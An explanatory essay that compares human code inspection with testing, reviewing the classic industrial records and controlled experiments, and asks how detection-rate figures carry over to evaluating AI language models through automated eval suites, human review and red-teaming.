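# Human review or automated tests: which finds more failures per hour, in software and in AI models

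## Inspection, testing and how a detection rate is counted

Software inspection and software testing are two ways of finding mistakes in a program. In an inspection, people read the code, or the documents it is based on, without running anything. In a test, somebody runs the program on chosen inputs and compares what it does with what it should do. Researchers have compared the two since the 1970s. Their results are mixed, though people often cite them as showing that reading code finds more defects per hour than testing does. In *What do we know about defect detection methods*, Runeson, Andersson and colleagues (2006) compared 12 studies, found the results somewhat inconclusive, and advised inspecting requirements and designs but testing code.

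Developers of AI language models now face a similar choice. They can pay people to read a model's outputs or attack the model, or they can pay engineers to build automated tests. If they have, say, 60 hours of skilled work available before a release, they must decide how to divide those hours, and dividing them badly leaves failures for users to find. NIST, the US standards agency, suggested in its January 2026 notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. It also asked the public when such benchmarks are more or less useful than other kinds of evaluation.

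Whether the old finding about code helps with this decision depends on what people do in each case and which hours one counts.

### How an inspection runs

Formal inspection comes from IBM. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) set out the procedure for a team of four. A moderator leads, preferably a competent programmer from an unrelated project. The other members are the program's designer, its coder and a tester.

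The team starts with an overview if the design is new. Each member then studies the documents alone, using checklists and a ranking of the error types from recent inspections. At the meeting, a reader, usually the coder, paraphrases the material aloud, and the team covers every piece of logic and every branch at least once. The team pursues each question only until they recognise an error. The moderator records its type and severity, and they move on. Fagan ruled out looking for solutions during the meeting because he thought a team worked best with one objective at a time. Afterwards the author fixes every recorded error, a step Fagan called rework, and the moderator checks the fixes. If the fixes changed more than five percent of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

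Inspection is labor-intensive. For systems programming, Fagan budgeted 90 to 100 person-hours from overview to final check, and he advised sessions of no more than two hours because most teams find less after that. His hourly rates of progress give a rough breakdown for a thousand lines of design. Each of four people spends about two hours on the overview, ten on preparation and just under eight in meetings, and rework adds 20 hours, for a total of 99. On these figures, repair takes about a fifth of the time, so a comparison with a test that only shows that something is wrong should exclude those 20 hours.

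### Faults, failures and tests

A fault is a mistake in the code, or in other source material such as a design, that can cause wrong behaviour. A failure is wrong behaviour that somebody sees when the program runs. Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of $50 or more, and the programmer has typed "more than 50". The fault sits in one line. The failure appears only when a customer's order comes to exactly $50. According to ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus of an international board that certifies software testers, some faults cause a failure whenever the faulty code runs, others only in specific circumstances, and some never do. Many studies do not separate faults from failures, and "defect" is the umbrella word for both. (ISTQB itself uses "defect" for the fault alone and calls inspection "static testing", which can confuse a reader who moves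 between sources.)

A unit test runs one piece of a program in isolation, such as the function that calculates the delivery charge. An integration test runs several pieces together, such as the basket, the delivery charge and the payment page, to check that they work together correctly. An automated test suite is a stored set of inputs and a program that runs them and checks the results. Programmers rerun the suite after each change to see whether they have broken anything that used to work, which is called regression testing.

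Testing requires an oracle, which is whatever decides if each result is right. According to SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, a chapter of the software engineering profession's reference guide, an oracle can be human or mechanical. A one-line rule is enough for the delivery charge. For other outputs, the oracle may be a second program, a model or a person.

Suppose a program should waive the delivery charge on orders of $50 or more, but waives it only on orders of more than $50. An inspector who notices the words "more than" has found the fault and knows where it is. A tester who sees a delivery charge on a $50 order has found a failure, which someone must still reproduce and trace to the line responsible. Runeson, Stefik and Andrews (2014), in *Variation Factors in the Design and Analysis of Replicated Controlled Experiments*, distinguish detection, which is observing a failure, from localization,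 which is finding the fault that caused it. A study that stops timing testers at detection makes testing look faster than it is compared with inspection, because the inspectors' hours already include locating the fault.

A failure cannot always be traced to one definite fault, because several different changes to the program might each remove it. SWEBOK's solution is to refer instead to failure-causing inputs, the sets of inputs that make a failure appear. For a language model, this is usually the only workable approach.

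### Evaluation suites and red-teaming

A language model produces text by calculating with billions of numbers set during training. No programmer wrote the rules that determine its answers, so developers check models mostly by running them.

An evaluation suite is the AI model's equivalent of an automated test suite. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with set inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at it. Developers run several trials per task because outputs vary from run to run. A grader, which is an automated oracle, then marks the result. Some graders are ordinary code that checks, for example, whether a refund appears in the database, and others are language models that apply written criteria. For an AI agent, meaning a model that uses tools over many steps, a transcript records everything the agent wrote and did during the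 task. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government institutes that evaluate advanced AI, describes it as adversarial probing for vulnerabilities and excludes it from its guidance on ordinary evaluations, though it notes that some red-teaming can run automatically. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes three forms. In manual red-teaming, people write the prompts, talk to the model and assess its answers. In automated red-teaming, a model or a set of templates generates the attacks, and sometimes a classifier assesses the answers. Mixed methods use a program to generate more prompts from ones that people wrote. Manual red-teaming resembles exploratory testing,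 an older software practice in which the tester learns about the program, designs tests and runs them at the same time.

### Reviewing outputs is a form of testing

Reviewing a model's answers involves reading, as code inspection does, but it is testing with a human oracle because the reviewer judges the results of a run. The same is true of red-teaming and of reading an agent's transcript line by line. All three find failures. A reviewer who sees a model recommend a dangerous dose of a drug, for example, knows that the answer is wrong but not what in the model or its training produced it.

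For an AI model, the closest equivalents to reading code are reading its written instructions, searching its training data and studying its internal workings, though none is an exact match.

The finding about code therefore does not automatically apply to AI models. Where inspectors have an advantage, some of it plausibly comes from reading the source code. They can notice a branch that no test has exercised, and when they find a fault, they also know where it is. A reviewer of model outputs has neither benefit and sees only the behaviour that a particular set of inputs produced. People may still be better than automated suites at finding model failures, but this would have to be for other reasons, such as better judgement or more inventive prompts, and the claim needs its own evidence.

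Ahmad and colleagues note that red-teamers contribute in two main ways, by writing prompts and by evaluating outputs. A program can take over either job. A person can judge answers to stored prompts, or an automated grader can mark the results of attacks that a person wrote. If a study reports that people found more failures than a test suite did, it is useful to ask whether they wrote better prompts or marked the answers better.

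### The formula, and three figures it is easy to confuse with it

The detection rate of a method is the number of distinct valid defects it finds per hour of human work. For a model, where the defects are failures:

detection rate = distinct valid failures / (hours to build + hours to run + hours to check)

"Distinct" means that 500 prompts which exploit the same weakness count once. "Valid" excludes false alarms, and these can be numerous. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a set of tasks for AI agents. A researcher then found, among other problems, that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs to the test and a switch to a less restrictive set-up for the agent, the score rose to 95%. Many of the original "failures" belonged to the test and its set-up. That is why the hours to check stand in the denominator: somebody has to read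 what the grader flagged. (Two further troubles, that a model can fail on one run and pass on the next, and that people disagree about what a failure is, affect the top of the fraction for every method.)

Researchers differ on which hours they count. In *Efficiency Analysis of Defect-Detection Techniques*, Wagner (2004) divides the faults found by the person-hours spent, including time for setting up and for locating and removing the faults. He argues that removal is easier after an inspection than after a functional test, and that a fair measure should reflect this. That seems right for a manager who has to ship working software, but it means his rates are not comparable with those from a study that stops at detection. The case for leaving repair out is stronger for AI models, because the repair may be a new round of training that addresses hundreds of failures at once, and nobody could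 say how many of its hours went to each one.

Effectiveness is the share of the existing defects that a method finds. (Fagan called this share "error detection efficiency", though it is not a rate.) Calculating it requires knowing how many defects there are, and Wagner reasonably asks how anyone could know that for a real program. A method can have a high rate and low effectiveness if it finds the easy defects quickly and then finds few others. *Determining Inspection Cost-Effectiveness by Combining Project Data and Expert Opinion*, by Freimut, Briand and Vollei, makes a similar point about money. In its example, two projects would each spend 1,000 units on testing if they held no inspections. One spends 10 units on inspections and saves 100; the other spends 60 and saves 600. Both save ten units for each unit spent, yet their total costs are 910 and 460. Freimut and colleagues also object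 to comparing defects per unit of cost across different inspections, since inspectors find defects faster in a document that has many of them. Two methods need to work on the same material, preferably on separate copies from which no defects have been removed, because whichever goes first finds the easy defects.

Cost per defect is the total hours or money spent on a method, divided by the number of distinct defects it found. In hours, it is the reciprocal of the detection rate if both exclude repair, so 0.5 defects per hour is two hours per defect. A method with a higher detection rate can still cost more money per defect, because a specialist's hour and an hour of computing have very different prices.

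Success rate is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which a red-teamer produced a failure, and it doesn't account for time. Suppose a program makes 1,000 attempts per hour of human work and succeeds in 1% of them, while a person makes four attempts an hour and succeeds in half. If every success is a different failure, the program has five times the person's detection rate, even though the person has fifty times the program's success rate.

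None of these figures accounts for how serious a defect is. Wagner cites a software study in which a third of the faults would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of running, on average, and only two percent would each cause one more than once in 50 years. An hour spent finding a fault from that two percent is worth many hours spent finding the others.

### Spreading the cost of a suite over many versions

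An automated test suite takes the most work before it has found any failures. SWEBOK's fourth edition says that reusable software tests take extra time to plan and design, and it lists lower cost and effort later among their benefits. A good deal therefore depends on how much later those savings come, as an invented example shows.

Suppose an automated test suite takes 40 hours to build and 2 hours to run and check on each version of a model. It finds 21 failures in the first version and 6 new ones in each of the next nine. A human reviewer needs no preparation and finds one failure per hour on every version.

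| Versions checked | Suite: total failures | Suite: total hours | Suite: failures per hour | Reviewer: failures in the same hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 42 | 0.50 | 42 |
| 6 | 51 | 52 | 0.98 | 52 |
| 7 | 57 | 54 | 1.06 | 54 |
| 10 | 75 | 60 | 1.25 | 60 |

After one version, the reviewer has found twice as many failures as the suite for the same amount of work. The suite overtakes the reviewer at the seventh version, and after ten it has found 25% more. A study that compared them on only the first version and one that followed them for a year would therefore reach opposite conclusions, even if both were done correctly.

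The result depends heavily on the assumption that the suite finds 6 new failures in each later version. Each of those versions takes 2 hours of work on the suite, so the suite gains on the reviewer only while it finds more than two new failures per version. With exactly two, its rate would be 0.65 per hour after ten versions and would never catch up. A decline of that kind is fairly likely. ISTQB lists "tests wear out" among its seven principles of testing, since repeated tests become worse at finding new defects. According to Anthropic, once an agent passes every task it could pass, the suite can still reveal when something old breaks but no longer shows what to improve. If someone also had to spend four hours revising the suite for each version after the first, the ten-version rate would fall from 1.25 to 0.78. The reviewer's steady rate of one failure per hour is also generous, given that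 Anthropic lists fatigue and uneven coverage among the drawbacks of manual review.

Descript, a company that makes video-editing software, reuses a test suite in this way. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes how the suite replays real user projects for each change of model and reports on quality, cost, speed and errors in under six hours. Most of that time is presumably waiting rather than work, so it does not give a detection rate, but it does suggest that checking one more version takes little work once the system exists.

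An automated test suite's detection rate can depend on earlier human work. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, human red-teamers first found gaps in areas such as sexually explicit and misleading images. OpenAI then had GPT-4 write more prompts like theirs and used these to build automated evaluations. Ahmad and colleagues recommend this as a way to get more out of red-teaming, which they call resource intensive in both time and money. But if the hours counted for building such a suite leave out the red-teamers' time, its detection rate includes their discoveries without the hours they spent making them.

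## IBM's code inspections and later industrial records

The claim that reading code finds more defects per hour than testing comes largely from the records of companies that adopted inspection. In the earliest of these records, from IBM, Fagan followed one component of a large operating system. Three programmers designed the component and 13 coded it. A team inspected the complete design before coding began. Inspectors reviewed the code after it compiled cleanly and before any unit tests. After the unit tests, they met again to check that the programmers had carried out the whole test plan.

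### Hours saved and lost at IBM

Fagan reported his results as programmer hours saved per thousand lines of code, after subtracting the time spent on inspections and repairs. The design inspection saved 94 hours and the code inspection saved 51, but the inspection after unit testing took 20 hours more than it saved. Without it, the total saving would have been 145 hours instead of 125.

So inspection did not always save time, even in the study that made it famous. Two earlier inspections and a round of tests had already removed many errors before the last inspection, and the inspectors were then checking how the tests had gone rather than looking for errors in the program. However, the figures cover only the coding stage, and Fagan did not directly measure the savings in later stages, so the last inspection may have saved enough time there to make up for the time it took.

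Fagan compared the inspected component with IBM's earlier work, done without design and code inspections. With the earlier productivity set at 100, the inspected component reached 123. People sometimes work harder because they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect), so Fagan later drew a random sample of ordinary work, after inspections had become routine. It scored 122, which is fairly good evidence that this effect did not cause the gain. But IBM never chose at random which of a set of similar components to inspect, so the earlier work may have differed in other ways, such as its difficulty or the skill of its programmers.

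Fagan also compared inspections with walk-throughs, which are looser meetings run by the designer or coder without a trained moderator. Walk-throughs mix the search for errors with discussion of other possible designs. In equivalent testing after the unit tests, the inspected sample had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines than a walk-through sample. This result favours formal over informal reading, but it doesn't show whether reading beats testing.

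In one systems-programming case, design and code inspections found about two-thirds of all errors detected during development. At Aetna, an insurance company, inspections found 82% of the errors in a COBOL program of 4,439 statements, counting errors detected up to six months after release. Aetna's two programmers also finished in 46.5 days, 25% less than the 62 days the company's estimating software had predicted, though the size of that saving depends on the forecast's accuracy. Fagan warned that IBM's results could not represent every situation.

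### Bell-Northern Research and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

In *Experience with inspection in ultralarge-scale development*, Russell (1991) presented a much larger study, conducted in 1988, of 2.5 million lines of code at Bell-Northern Research, a Canadian telecommunications laboratory. Inspectors found about one defect per person-hour. Russell also calculated that each hour of inspection avoided 33 hours of maintenance. His article is now the source for slogans such as IfSQ's *Inspection is up to 20 times more efficient than testing*.

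The 33 hours come from repairs to released software, where each defect that a customer reported took an average of 4.5 working days, or just under 34 hours, to fix. Porter, Siy and Votta (1995), in *A Review of Software Inspections*, object that this treats every defect that inspectors found as one that would otherwise have reached customers. Testers would have caught some of them first. Suppose they would have caught 80%, taking six hours for each. The average time saved per defect then falls from 34 hours to about 11.5. In effect, Russell's calculation compares inspection with waiting for customers to report defects, so it cannot show that inspection is more efficient than testing.

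NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs unmanned space missions, kept more detailed records. *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*, by Kelly, Sherif and Hops, covers 203 inspections on five projects between 1987 and 1990. In an average inspection, about five people spent a combined 27.7 hours and found 4.2 major defects and 13 minor ones. Finding a defect took 1.1 hours, and fixing it and checking the fix took another 0.5. In formal testing, JPL projects from around that time spent an average of 5 to 17 hours on each defect.

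The 5 to 17 hours cover only fixing, so the comparable inspection figure is 0.5 hours, not 1.6. The comparison shows that repairs took much less time after an inspection. It doesn't show that inspection finds defects faster, because it leaves out how long testers took to find them.

The JPL figures have other limits as evidence about code. Only 34 of the 203 inspections were of code; the rest were of requirements, designs and test documents. Lack of clarity was among the most common kinds of defect, and testing a running program would not detect an unclear sentence in a design. JPL classed a defect as major if it would make the system fail in operation or miss a requirement. Dividing all the finding time by the number of major defects gives about 4.5 hours each, which somewhat overstates the time because some of it went on minor defects. Kelly and colleagues also excluded eleven reports of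 inspections that had broken basic rules, so their averages describe inspections that teams ran properly.

*Improving Quality Through Software Inspections* (Wiegers, 1995) reports that JPL estimated its net savings from 300 inspections at $7.5 million, or $25,000 per inspection. According to an earlier JPL account, reviewed by Porter and colleagues, inspection cost $105 per defect and saved $1,700 per defect in testing and repair, but the account gives no basis for the second figure. At that rate, an inspection would have to find about 15 defects to save $25,000. The average inspection in the sample that Kelly and colleagues analysed found only about four major defects, so the $25,000 estimate seems to value minor defects as highly as major ones.

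### Which method goes first

In most of these records, inspectors worked before testers, which gave inspection an advantage. Suppose a program has 60 easy faults, which take 1.5 hours each to find by either method, and 40 hard ones, which take six hours each. If the inspectors find all the easy faults first, the testers have only hard ones left to find and appear four times slower, even though the two methods are equally good.

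In *Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks for Development Projects*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) took 1.46 hours per defect as the most likely value for code inspection and six hours for testing. The reports they accepted ranged from 0.67 to 2.7 hours for inspection and from 4.5 to 17 hours for testing. They noted that defects left over from an earlier phase may be harder to find than average, and that it is often unclear whether a report counts only the time to find a defect or also the time to fix it. The 17-hour figure for testing is JPL's figure for repair.

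In an analysis on iSixSigma, a website about quality management, inspectors found twice as many defects in untested code as in tested code, so the order of inspection and testing mattered. But even in tested code, finding and fixing a defect by inspection cost less than half as much as by testing.

A case at Bull HN, a computer manufacturer, also favors inspection. Engineers there had rewritten about 1,200 lines of code, and testing was taking them six hours per failure. They stopped testing, inspected the code instead and found defects in less than one hour each. Of the industrial records, this comes closest to a comparison on the same code, with testing done first. But it covers only one small program, and the team switched methods because testing was going slowly, so it probably shows testing at its worst.

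Fagan had a similar experience before he worked on software. In *A History of Software Inspections* (2002), he recalls asking teams of engineers to examine hardware designs that had already been exhaustively tested. The teams found many defects that the tests had missed. On this evidence, inspecting before testing explains part of inspection's lead, but probably not all of it.

### Benefits overstated, costs understated

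Porter and colleagues accepted that inspections find defects but concluded that published studies often overstated the benefits and understated the costs.

One objection is that inspection and testing find different things. In an industrial study of more than 100 inspections, 60% of the issues reviewers recorded had no effect on how the program behaved. Such issues may be worth fixing, but testing would never have found them, so the cost of finding them by testing should not be counted as a saving from inspection.

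Removing defects early does not shorten testing in proportion because, in the reviewers' experience, testers run the same tests whether or not anyone has inspected the code. If testers have been spending ten hours per defect, an inspection that removes 40 defects would therefore not save 400 hours of testing.

Hewlett-Packard's figures for a sales and inventory system show how much the result depends on these choices. Inspections took 90 hours, including repairs, and found 12 critical defects and 78 noncritical ones. Unit and module testing took 310 hours, some of it machine time, and found and fixed another 51 defects, at about six hours each. The company estimated that inspection saved 618 hours, assuming that each critical defect would otherwise have taken 20 hours of system testing and each noncritical one six hours of maintenance. Porter and colleagues thought 20 hours was too high,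 given how long the earlier tests had taken, and suggested that counting only the critical defects might be more accurate. The following table applies both suggestions to the company's numbers.

| Defects counted | Hours avoided per critical defect | Net hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Critical and noncritical | 20 | 618 |
| Critical and noncritical | 6 | 450 |
| Critical only | 20 | 150 |
| Critical only | 6 | −18 |

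The last row probably understates the benefit of inspection, since it includes the time spent on noncritical defects but not the value of finding them. Still, the same 90 hours of work can appear as a large saving or a small loss.

The main cost missing from a count of person-hours is delay. A typical release of AT&T's 5ESS telephone switch involved about 1,500 inspections, each of which had to be scheduled for a time when four or more participants could meet. Porter and colleagues estimated that inspections lengthened one release from 60 weeks to 70. A product that arrives ten weeks late may lose sales to a competitor.

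They also pointed out that some of the most influential data were 20 years old, and that better tools and faster machines had since made some kinds of testing cheaper. (The data are now 50 years old.)

### The trial at Lucent

In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned inspection methods on a real project, which the earlier studies had not done. The project was a compiler for the developers of the same telephone switch, at Lucent Technologies, AT&T's former equipment business. Over 18 months, the compiler's developers held 88 code inspections. For each one, the researchers randomly set the number of reviewers at one, two or four and drew their names from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Some pieces of code went to two separate teams, and in some of those cases the author had to repair the defects the first team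 found before the second team began.

Two reviewers found as many defects as four, and one found fewer. Four reviewers spent significantly more hours than two, so they found fewer defects per hour. Two teams did no better than one team with the same total number of people. When defects found by one team of two had to be repaired before a second team of two began, the typical wait from request to meeting doubled from 10 working days to 20, and the researchers dropped that arrangement after four inspections.

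The trial did not include testing, so it cannot be used to compare the speed of the two methods. It does show that a detection rate can easily mislead if it counts issues that are not defects. Of the issues that the teams recorded at their meetings, 22% were false alarms, 60% concerned readability or coding style, and 18% were true defects. The median inspection took 22 person-hours per thousand lines, excluding repair, and the median yield was 12 true defects per thousand lines, or very roughly 1.8 hours per defect. If the researchers had counted every issue as a defect, the same inspections would have appeared to find one about every 20 minutes.

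### What the defenders reply

Fagan attributes disappointing results mainly to organisations that carry out only part of his process, or carry it out badly. He calls the belief that inspections delay projects a myth. By his account, inspections take 20 to 30% of the effort in the first half of development, but teams recover that effort because they have fewer defects to repair later. He also says that more than half of what companies call testing is repair, and he would rename it "Defect Rework".

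Some evidence supports the point about execution. Porter and colleagues describe a study by Rifkin and Deimel, who had noticed that inspections reduced the number of defects testers found but did little to reduce the number customers found. They gave one group of 30 to 35 professionals a day and a half of training in how to read and understand programs. Customer reports of defects then fell by 90%, while two other groups showed no change. With only three groups, something else about that group's work could explain the drop, but the result suggests that many inspectors were never taught to read code well.

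However, if every poor result counts as poor execution, no result could count against inspection. Fagan also had a business interest in the method, since he headed a company that taught it. He did concede that tools could find many of the items on his original checklists. He had dropped the checklists for that reason, which left people free to look for defects that tests could detect only with a lot of effort.

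Other defenders point to the overall return. Radice, in *Improving Code Quality with Software Inspections*, describes it as perhaps one of the quickest available to software developers. Briand and colleagues tried to put a number on it with this formula:

share of defect costs saved = effectiveness of inspection × (1 − hours per defect in inspection / hours per defect in testing)

Briand and colleagues' most likely values were that code inspection finds 57% of defects at 1.46 hours each and that testing takes six hours per defect, which gives a saving of 43%. They then drew values at random from the published ranges 2,000 times. Adding code inspection to testing saved 39% on average and never less than 13%. However, the formula assumes that each defect found by inspection would otherwise have taken the average testing time, an assumption that Porter and colleagues reject. Companies with good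 results are also more likely to publish them. Briand and colleagues acknowledged this bias but doubted that it was large enough to undermine their benchmarks.

The case for inspection is strongest for requirements and design documents. They cannot be run, so testing is not an alternative at that stage, and a mistake that survives may spread into everything programmers build on them. IBM's largest saving, 94 hours per thousand lines, came from inspecting the design, and five out of six inspections in the JPL sample covered something other than code. These results are a good reason to inspect designs, but people often cite them as evidence about reading code.

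## The Maryland and NASA experiment on reading and testing code

In the industrial records, inspectors usually reached the code before testers did. An experiment can remove that advantage by giving each method an untouched copy of the same program. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, with students at the University of Maryland and professionals from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation, a software company. People usually cite the 1987 journal version for the claim that reading code finds about 80% more faults per hour than testing does, as in IfSQ's *Inspection is 80% faster than testing*. The claim is accurate for the 32 professionals but not for the 42 students, and nobody in the experiment carried out an inspection.

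### People, programs and faults

The experiment had three phases. Students from a software design course took part in the first two, 29 in autumn 1982 and 13 in autumn 1983. They averaged less than two years of professional experience. The 32 professionals took part in autumn 1984. They wrote ground-support software for satellites, averaged ten years of experience, and mostly tested their programs against the specification. A four-hour tutorial introduced them to all three methods in the experiment.

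There were four programs, with 34 known faults between them:

- a text formatter (169 lines, nine faults)
- a plotting routine (145 lines, six faults)
- a set of routines for handling lists of numbers (147 lines, seven faults)
- a database of bibliographic references (365 lines, 12 faults)

The original programmers had made the faults in the list and database programs, while the other two programs had a mixture of original and planted faults. Each phase used three of the four programs. Each person applied every method once, to a different program each time, so a strong programmer could not give one method an advantage. Everyone in a phase worked on the same program on the same day, so nobody could pass on what they had found.

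### The three methods

The text formatter shows how the methods differ. It is supposed to arrange a short text in lines of at most 30 characters and reduce each run of blanks to one. Two of its faults are that the code sets the limit at 31 and doesn't reduce runs of blanks.

In code reading by stepwise abstraction, readers have the specification and the code but cannot run the program. They start with the smallest self-contained pieces, such as loops, and describe what each one does. They combine these descriptions into a description of each routine, and then of the whole program, which they compare with the specification. A reader of the formatter would arrive at the description "lines of up to 31 characters" and find that the specification allows only 30.

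In functional testing, testers have the specification and a running program but not the code. They group inputs that the program should handle in the same way, and choose test inputs near the edges of each group. A 30-letter word should fit on a line and a 31-letter word should produce an error message, so a tester would try both. The program wrongly accepts the 31-letter word, so the tester finds a failure if they notice that it did.

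In structural testing, testers started with the code and a description of the input format. They wrote tests until a coverage tool showed that every statement in the program had run at least once. For the formatter, they needed at least one word that was too long, because otherwise the statement that prints the error message would never run. They received the specification only after finishing these tests. They compared it with their existing output and could not run the program again. The formatter has no statement for shortening runs of blanks, so a tester could reach 100% coverage without ever typing two blanks in a row.

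After each session, people estimated how long they had spent looking for faults. The hours are therefore self-reported, and they do not include repair.

### Faults found, in total and per hour

| Group | Faults per program: reading | Functional | Structural | Faults per hour: reading | Functional | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students (1982) | 4.10 | 4.45 | 3.28 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
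| 13 students (1983) | 3.00 | 3.77 | 3.08 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 32 professionals (1984) | 5.09 | 4.47 | 3.25 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Basili and Selby estimated that the professionals found 1.24 more faults per program by reading than by testing, averaging the two kinds of test. They estimated that reading also found 1.49 more faults per hour, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 2.23. The average rates were 3.33 faults per hour for reading, 1.84 for functional testing and 1.82 for structural testing. Reading's rate was therefore about 80% higher than the average testing rate, though the confidence interval allows for a lead of about 40% to about 120%.

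IfSQ's *Inspection is nearly twice as fast* reports 3.3 defects per hour for inspection and 1.8 for testing at NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, and credits them to a different article from 1987. These figures match the professionals' averages in the Maryland and NASA experiment, so they may come from that experiment and not be separate evidence.

An average of individual rates gives a lot of weight to very fast sessions. The fastest professional session, at 14 faults per hour, must have been a reading session, because the testers' rates varied too little to include it. Without it, the readers' average falls to 2.99 faults per hour and their lead over the testers falls from 82% to 63%. The professionals' total time did not differ significantly between methods. If it was equal, dividing each method's total faults by its total hours would give readers a lead of only about 32%. This calculation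 is more useful to a manager with a fixed number of hours to allocate.

The list program probably accounts for much of reading's lead. Basili and Selby report that professionals were especially fast when they read it. Six of its seven faults look like one misunderstanding about where a list ends, repeated in six routines. One routine treats a list with a single element as empty, and another reports a length that is one too short. Each needs its own repair, so counting six faults is fair, but a reader who understands the mistake in one routine can find the others within minutes, while a tester has to try every routine. Reading also had the highest average rate in the first student group, which worked on this program, and the lowest in the second, which did not.

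That pattern could be chance, since neither student group showed a statistically significant difference in detection rate between the methods. In the first group, reading and functional testing found about the same number of faults, and structural testing found about one fewer per program. In the second group, the number of faults found did not differ significantly between the methods.

Another possible explanation is that reading well takes experience. Across all 74 people, those with more years of professional work found faults faster. But among the professionals, the more expert groups were not significantly faster than the junior group. Experience may help explain why the professionals were faster overall, but not clearly why they were faster at reading in particular.

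### Failures that testers saw and missed

The software that ran the programs secretly kept a copy of every test input, so Basili and Selby could work out which faults had shown up in the output, whether or not the tester had reported them. They did this for the first student group and the professionals.

On average, the tests made 68% of a program's faults visible, and testers noticed only 70.3% of those. So out of every 100 faults, roughly 32 never affected the output, 48 produced wrong output that the tester reported, and 20 produced wrong output that the tester did not notice. The students noticed 71% of the visible faults and the professionals 70%, so experience does not seem to have helped.

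If people who review the outputs of AI models miss failures at a similar rate, they miss about 30 failures for every 70 they report. They could easily miss a larger share, because Basili and Selby's testers had small programs and a precise specification, whereas a reviewer of AI outputs often has to decide what a good answer would be.

Among the professionals, functional and structural tests exposed about the same number of faults, but functional testers noticed 18.5 percentage points more of the exposed faults than structural testers did. A plausible reason is that functional testers chose their inputs from the specification, so they knew what to expect before running each test, while structural testers saw the specification only afterwards. If so, reviewers of model outputs might miss fewer errors by writing down what a correct answer must contain before reading the model's answer.

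### How much people thought they had found

The professionals also estimated what share of the faults they had found. On average, they estimated 75% but had found 50%. Readers' estimates had a correlation of 0.79 with the share they had found, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship, compared with 0.57 for structural testers. Functional testers' estimates were unrelated to the share they had found.

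Basili (1997) recalls in *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies* that readers correctly thought they had found about half of the faults, while functional testers wrongly thought they had found nearly all of them. Even after the experiment, more than 90% of the participants believed that functional testing had worked best.

A tester who wrongly believes that few faults remain is likely to stop too early. People who attack or review an AI model are in much the same position as the functional testers, so their belief that they have been thorough is a poor reason to stop. A team would do better to plant some known failures and count how many its reviewers catch.

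### Which faults each method found

Reading was best at finding interface faults, where one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about something outside it. Readers found 47% of these, functional testers 31% and structural testers 25%. For example, the formatter fills its empty input buffer with the letter "z", so it ignores any line that begins with "z". A reader can see the letter in the code, but a tester will find the fault only by happening to begin a line with it.

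Functional testing found 67% of control faults, which send the program down the wrong path, compared with 49% for structural testing and 43% for reading. The 49% is a poor result for structural testing, which is designed to exercise the program's paths.

Structural testing was also worst at finding faults of omission, where the programmer has left something out. It found 39% of them, compared with 56% for reading and 61% for functional testing. Running every existing statement does not necessarily expose a missing one. Testers reached 97% coverage on average, and those with higher coverage did not find more faults. Reading and functional testing were good at finding different kinds of faults, which supports using both more than it supports replacing one with the other.

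### Lone readers and handwritten tests

The readers worked alone, with no moderator and no meeting, although IfSQ's heading uses the word "inspection". A team of four would have needed to find far more faults to match a lone reader's rate. In the testing, participants wrote their own tests, compared the output with the specification by eye and never reused the tests on a later version, so it was not automated in the sense that matters for AI models. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of manual work on one version of a program.

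Two features of the design worked against reading. The code had no comments, which Basili and Selby call a worst case for readers. The testers' hours also included only the time to detect failures, and adding the time to trace each one would have increased the professional readers' lead. But the programs were very small, which helped the readers, because reading a few hundred lines closely enough to describe everything they do is much easier than doing the same for a large system. Basili and Selby did not extend their results to other settings.

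### Hetzel's and Myers's earlier experiments

Two earlier experiments were less favourable to reading. Lott and Rombach (1996) describe both in detail in *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques*.

Hetzel's 1976 experiment had 39 participants, some graduate students and some professionals. Each read one program, tested another from its specification, and tested a third using both the specification and the code. The two kinds of testing were about equally effective, and reading was significantly less effective than either. Hetzel set time limits and collected little data on the hours people actually used, so his experiment gives no reliable detection rates. His testers noticed only about half of the failures that their tests had revealed, compared with 70% in the later experiment.

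In *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, Myers (1978) had 59 experienced professionals on a course for IBM employees look for 15 faults in a text formatter of 63 statements. Sixteen tested it from the specification alone, 16 tested it with both the specification and the code, and 27 formed teams of three, who read the code separately and then met for up to 90 minutes. The three methods found similar numbers of faults, on average about a third of the 15. But the reading teams spent the most time per fault, and the testers who could see the code spent the least.

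Myers's teams were closer to a real inspection than anything in Basili and Selby's experiment, and they were the slowest. But Myers did not assign people to methods at random, and the teams followed no set reading procedure, which weakens the comparison. Pairs of people who tested the program independently and then combined their findings did best on both faults found and time spent.

Basili suggests that reading did better in his experiment because his readers used a definite technique, while those in the earlier experiments were simply reading. This explanation fits Myers's teams, but it fits Hetzel's readers much less well. Their "disciplined reading", as Lott and Rombach describe it, also started with the smallest pieces of code, combined their effects into a description of the whole program and compared that with the specification. The choice of programs doesn't easily explain the disagreement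 either, because Basili and Selby took their database program from Hetzel and their text formatter from Myers, though they translated both and left out some of the formatter's more debatable faults. So in these three experiments, the only support for the claim that people find more faults per hour by reading comes from one group of 32 professionals.

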